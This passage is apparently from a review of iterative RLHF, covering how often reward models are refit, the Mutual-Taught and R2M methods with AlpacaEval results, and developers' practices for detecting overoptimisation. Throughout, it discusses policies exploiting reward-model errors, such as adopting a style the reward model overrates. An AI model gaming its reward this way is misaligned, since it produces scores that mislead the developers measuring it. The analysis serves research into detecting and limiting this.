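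Slow convergence can also look like a plateau. In the earlier example with a feedback slope of 0.8, each round of pooling changes the fitted slope less than the previous round did, but by round four the fitted slope has moved only a fifth of the way to its stable value.

Some overoptimisation remained after four rounds in every configuration. A reward model with 70 million parameters may be too small to reproduce the judgements of one with 7 billion, and a few thousand comparisons may be too few to train it to do so. Wolf and colleagues found that larger reward models consistently did better, which suggests that capacity was part of the problem, though larger models may also learn more from the same labels.

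The timing of refits may also matter, because each policy trains against a reward model trained only on earlier policies' outputs. Wolf and colleagues measured the difference between the distributions of learned and gold scores, after rescaling both to the same mean and variance. In every round, the difference grew again once the policy had moved well beyond the reward model's training data, and it grew fastest in round one. More frequent refits should reduce this difference, but the experiment didn't vary their timing within a round.

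Their measure can also miss serious errors, because it compares the two sets of scores as a whole instead of answer by answer. If the scores were spread symmetrically around their mean, a reward model that ranked every answer backwards would still match the gold model perfectly by this measure. In the final round, training on only the latest comparisons gave a consistently small difference but a lower true reward than pooling.

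### Updating the reward model without new judgements

New human labels are usually the most expensive part of a round. Ackermann and colleagues reweight old comparisons, and Gauthier and colleagues give the policy foresight. A developer can also update the reward model with labels that the training process generates itself.

Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*, update the reward model by assuming that training improves the policy. They start with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 policy and a reward model of the same size. The policy writes five answers to each prompt, the reward model ranks them, and DPO trains the policy on the ranking. The old and new policies then answer another set of prompts, and the reward model learns to prefer the new policy's answers. It also trains on comparisons from the first policy round, which the original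 reward model labelled.

In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) update the reward model after every policy step. Their method, R2M, gives the reward model access to the policy's hidden states, the internal numbers the policy computes as it processes a response. A small attention module combines these with the reward model's own representation of the text. After each step, R2M pairs the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt. It trains only the attention module and the final scoring layer on these pairs, so the updates take little enough compute to run continuously.

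The table compares frozen and updated reward models. The figures are length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, except in the last row, which gives win rates for summaries of Reddit posts. The R2M rows use RLOO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each response's score with the average score of the other responses to the same prompt.

| Method and policy | Start | Frozen reward model | Updated reward model |
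|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual-Taught, Llama 3 8B, two policy rounds | 23.1% | 43.4% | 54.1% |
| Mutual-Taught reward model, Mistral 7B, one round | 19.4% | 42.0% | 46.8% |
| R2M, Llama 3 8B | 22.9% | 28.4% | 34.5% |
| R2M, Qwen 2.5 3B | 15.5% | 21.9% | 24.8% |
| R2M, Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 42.3% | 75.3% | 81.6% |

The updated reward models did better in every comparison. In the first row, a third round with the frozen reward model still reached only 47.2%. It is less clear how much of the gain came from the updates.

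### What produced the gains?

Mutual-Taught led the frozen-reward method by 38.4% to 33.6% after the first policy round, although its reward model hadn't yet changed. The methods also differed in other ways, as Shi and colleagues chose the best of several saved policies in each Mutual-Taught round and gave the frozen-reward method a lower learning rate. The lead later grew from 4.8 to 10.7 points, so updating the reward model may account for roughly half of the final difference.

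The Mistral comparison better isolates the reward model's effect because the policy's training otherwise stayed the same. The gain was 4.8 points. The reward model had learned from Llama's outputs, not Mistral's, so it must have improved generally rather than only at judging one policy's outputs. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, its average accuracy rose from 84.7% to 87.0%. Nearly all of that gain came from reasoning questions, where accuracy rose by 9.3 points. Accuracy fell by 1.2 points on ordinary chat and rose by the same amount on hard chat questions, while the safety score didn't change.

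Old data helped here too. The policy did worse when the reward model learned only from comparisons between successive policies, and even worse when it learned only from the original reward model's labels.

Assuming that the newer policy is better becomes dangerous once the policy overoptimises. If the policy adopts a style that the reward model scores too highly, its new answers count as improvements, and training on them raises the reward model's score for that style even further. Shi and colleagues discard a pair if the current reward model scores the new answer much lower than the old one, but an overrated answer easily passes this filter.

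In a longer run, with the prompts divided among four policy rounds, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 34.7% to 41.0% and then 44.9%, but fell to 40.3% in the last round. In that round, the reward model still preferred the new policy's answers to its predecessor's 57.7% of the time. Shi and colleagues stop training when this figure falls below 60%, which would have detected the decline. But they chose that threshold partly from this run, so another project might need a different one.

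They also offer a proof that the method improves steadily and converges. The proof assumes that the generated labels are unbiased, an assumption that fails when the policy gets worse. In the proof, improvement means a rise in the average learned reward of ideal answers. Adding a constant to every score would also raise this average, so a higher value needn't mean a more accurate reward model.

R2M's labels also come from the reward model itself, but after training, that model's accuracy on held-out preference labels was 77.4% with the Qwen policy and 78.6% with Llama, compared with 72.3% for the frozen reward model. The hidden states seem to matter, because replacing them with random noise lowered the Llama policy's win rate to 25.4%, below the 28.4% it reached with the frozen reward model. Using real hidden states without training the new attention module gave a slightly lower win rate than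 the noise did.

These controls don't show that the updates have to happen in real time. Huang and colleagues could test this by training the attention module in advance, freezing it and then training a fresh policy. If that worked equally well, the gain would come from a better-informed reward model rather than from one that is updated as the policy changes.

Part of the gain doesn't depend on the training pairs. R2M's loss includes a term that widens the gaps between the scores of responses to the same prompt, to counter the flat rewards that appear late in training. With this term alone, and no loss for predicting which response is better, the Llama policy reached 31.5% and achieved about half of the improvement over the frozen reward model. Larger gaps change the policy more, much as a smaller β does. But R2M helped about as much with GRPO, an algorithm that rescales the rewards for each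 prompt, so the overall size of the gaps can't be the full explanation.

A simpler update gave mixed results. When Huang and colleagues refitted only the reward model's scoring layer to its own rankings, the Llama policy's win rate on chat rose from 28.4% to 31.0%, but the win rate on summaries fell from 75.3% to 66.9%. They describe this method as better than a frozen reward model, which is true only for chat. Frequent updates can do harm when the labels add no outside information.

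Neither project used human raters to measure success. GPT-4, the judge for AlpacaEval 2, may favor some of the same kinds of answers as the models that supplied the original training labels. Both projects show that a changing reward model can produce better benchmark scores than a fixed one, but neither tests a loop in which people correct the reward model in every round.

### What developers have done

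Developers began with human labels. In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic retrained their reward models about once a week. Wolf and colleagues report that Bai's team restarted each policy from the same fine-tuned model, which later proved the most robust option in simulation. According to Shi and colleagues, OpenAI's InstructGPT project that year also collected human judgements of outputs from the best current policy and trained a new reward model on them. Shi and colleagues cite Meta's Llama 2, from 2023, for the same approach, but consider this method too dependent on human labour to scale.

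Wolf and colleagues describe repeated RLHF as widely adopted in industry. They support this with three papers from 2019 to 2022, which are evidence of how the practice began but not of how often developers refresh their reward models now.

A developer who uses human labels has no gold model to help detect overoptimisation. Lambert describes how Bai and colleagues dealt with this by splitting their comparisons in half and training a 52-billion-parameter reward model on each half. They trained the policy with one reward model and scored it with both. If the policy's score rises on the first model but not on the other, the policy is probably exploiting errors specific to the first.

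This test needs no extra labels, but each reward model is trained on only half of the data. It also can't reveal errors that both models share. The two halves contain judgements from the same pool of raters on outputs from the same policies. If those policies never produced a certain kind of good answer, both models could score it too low and still agree.
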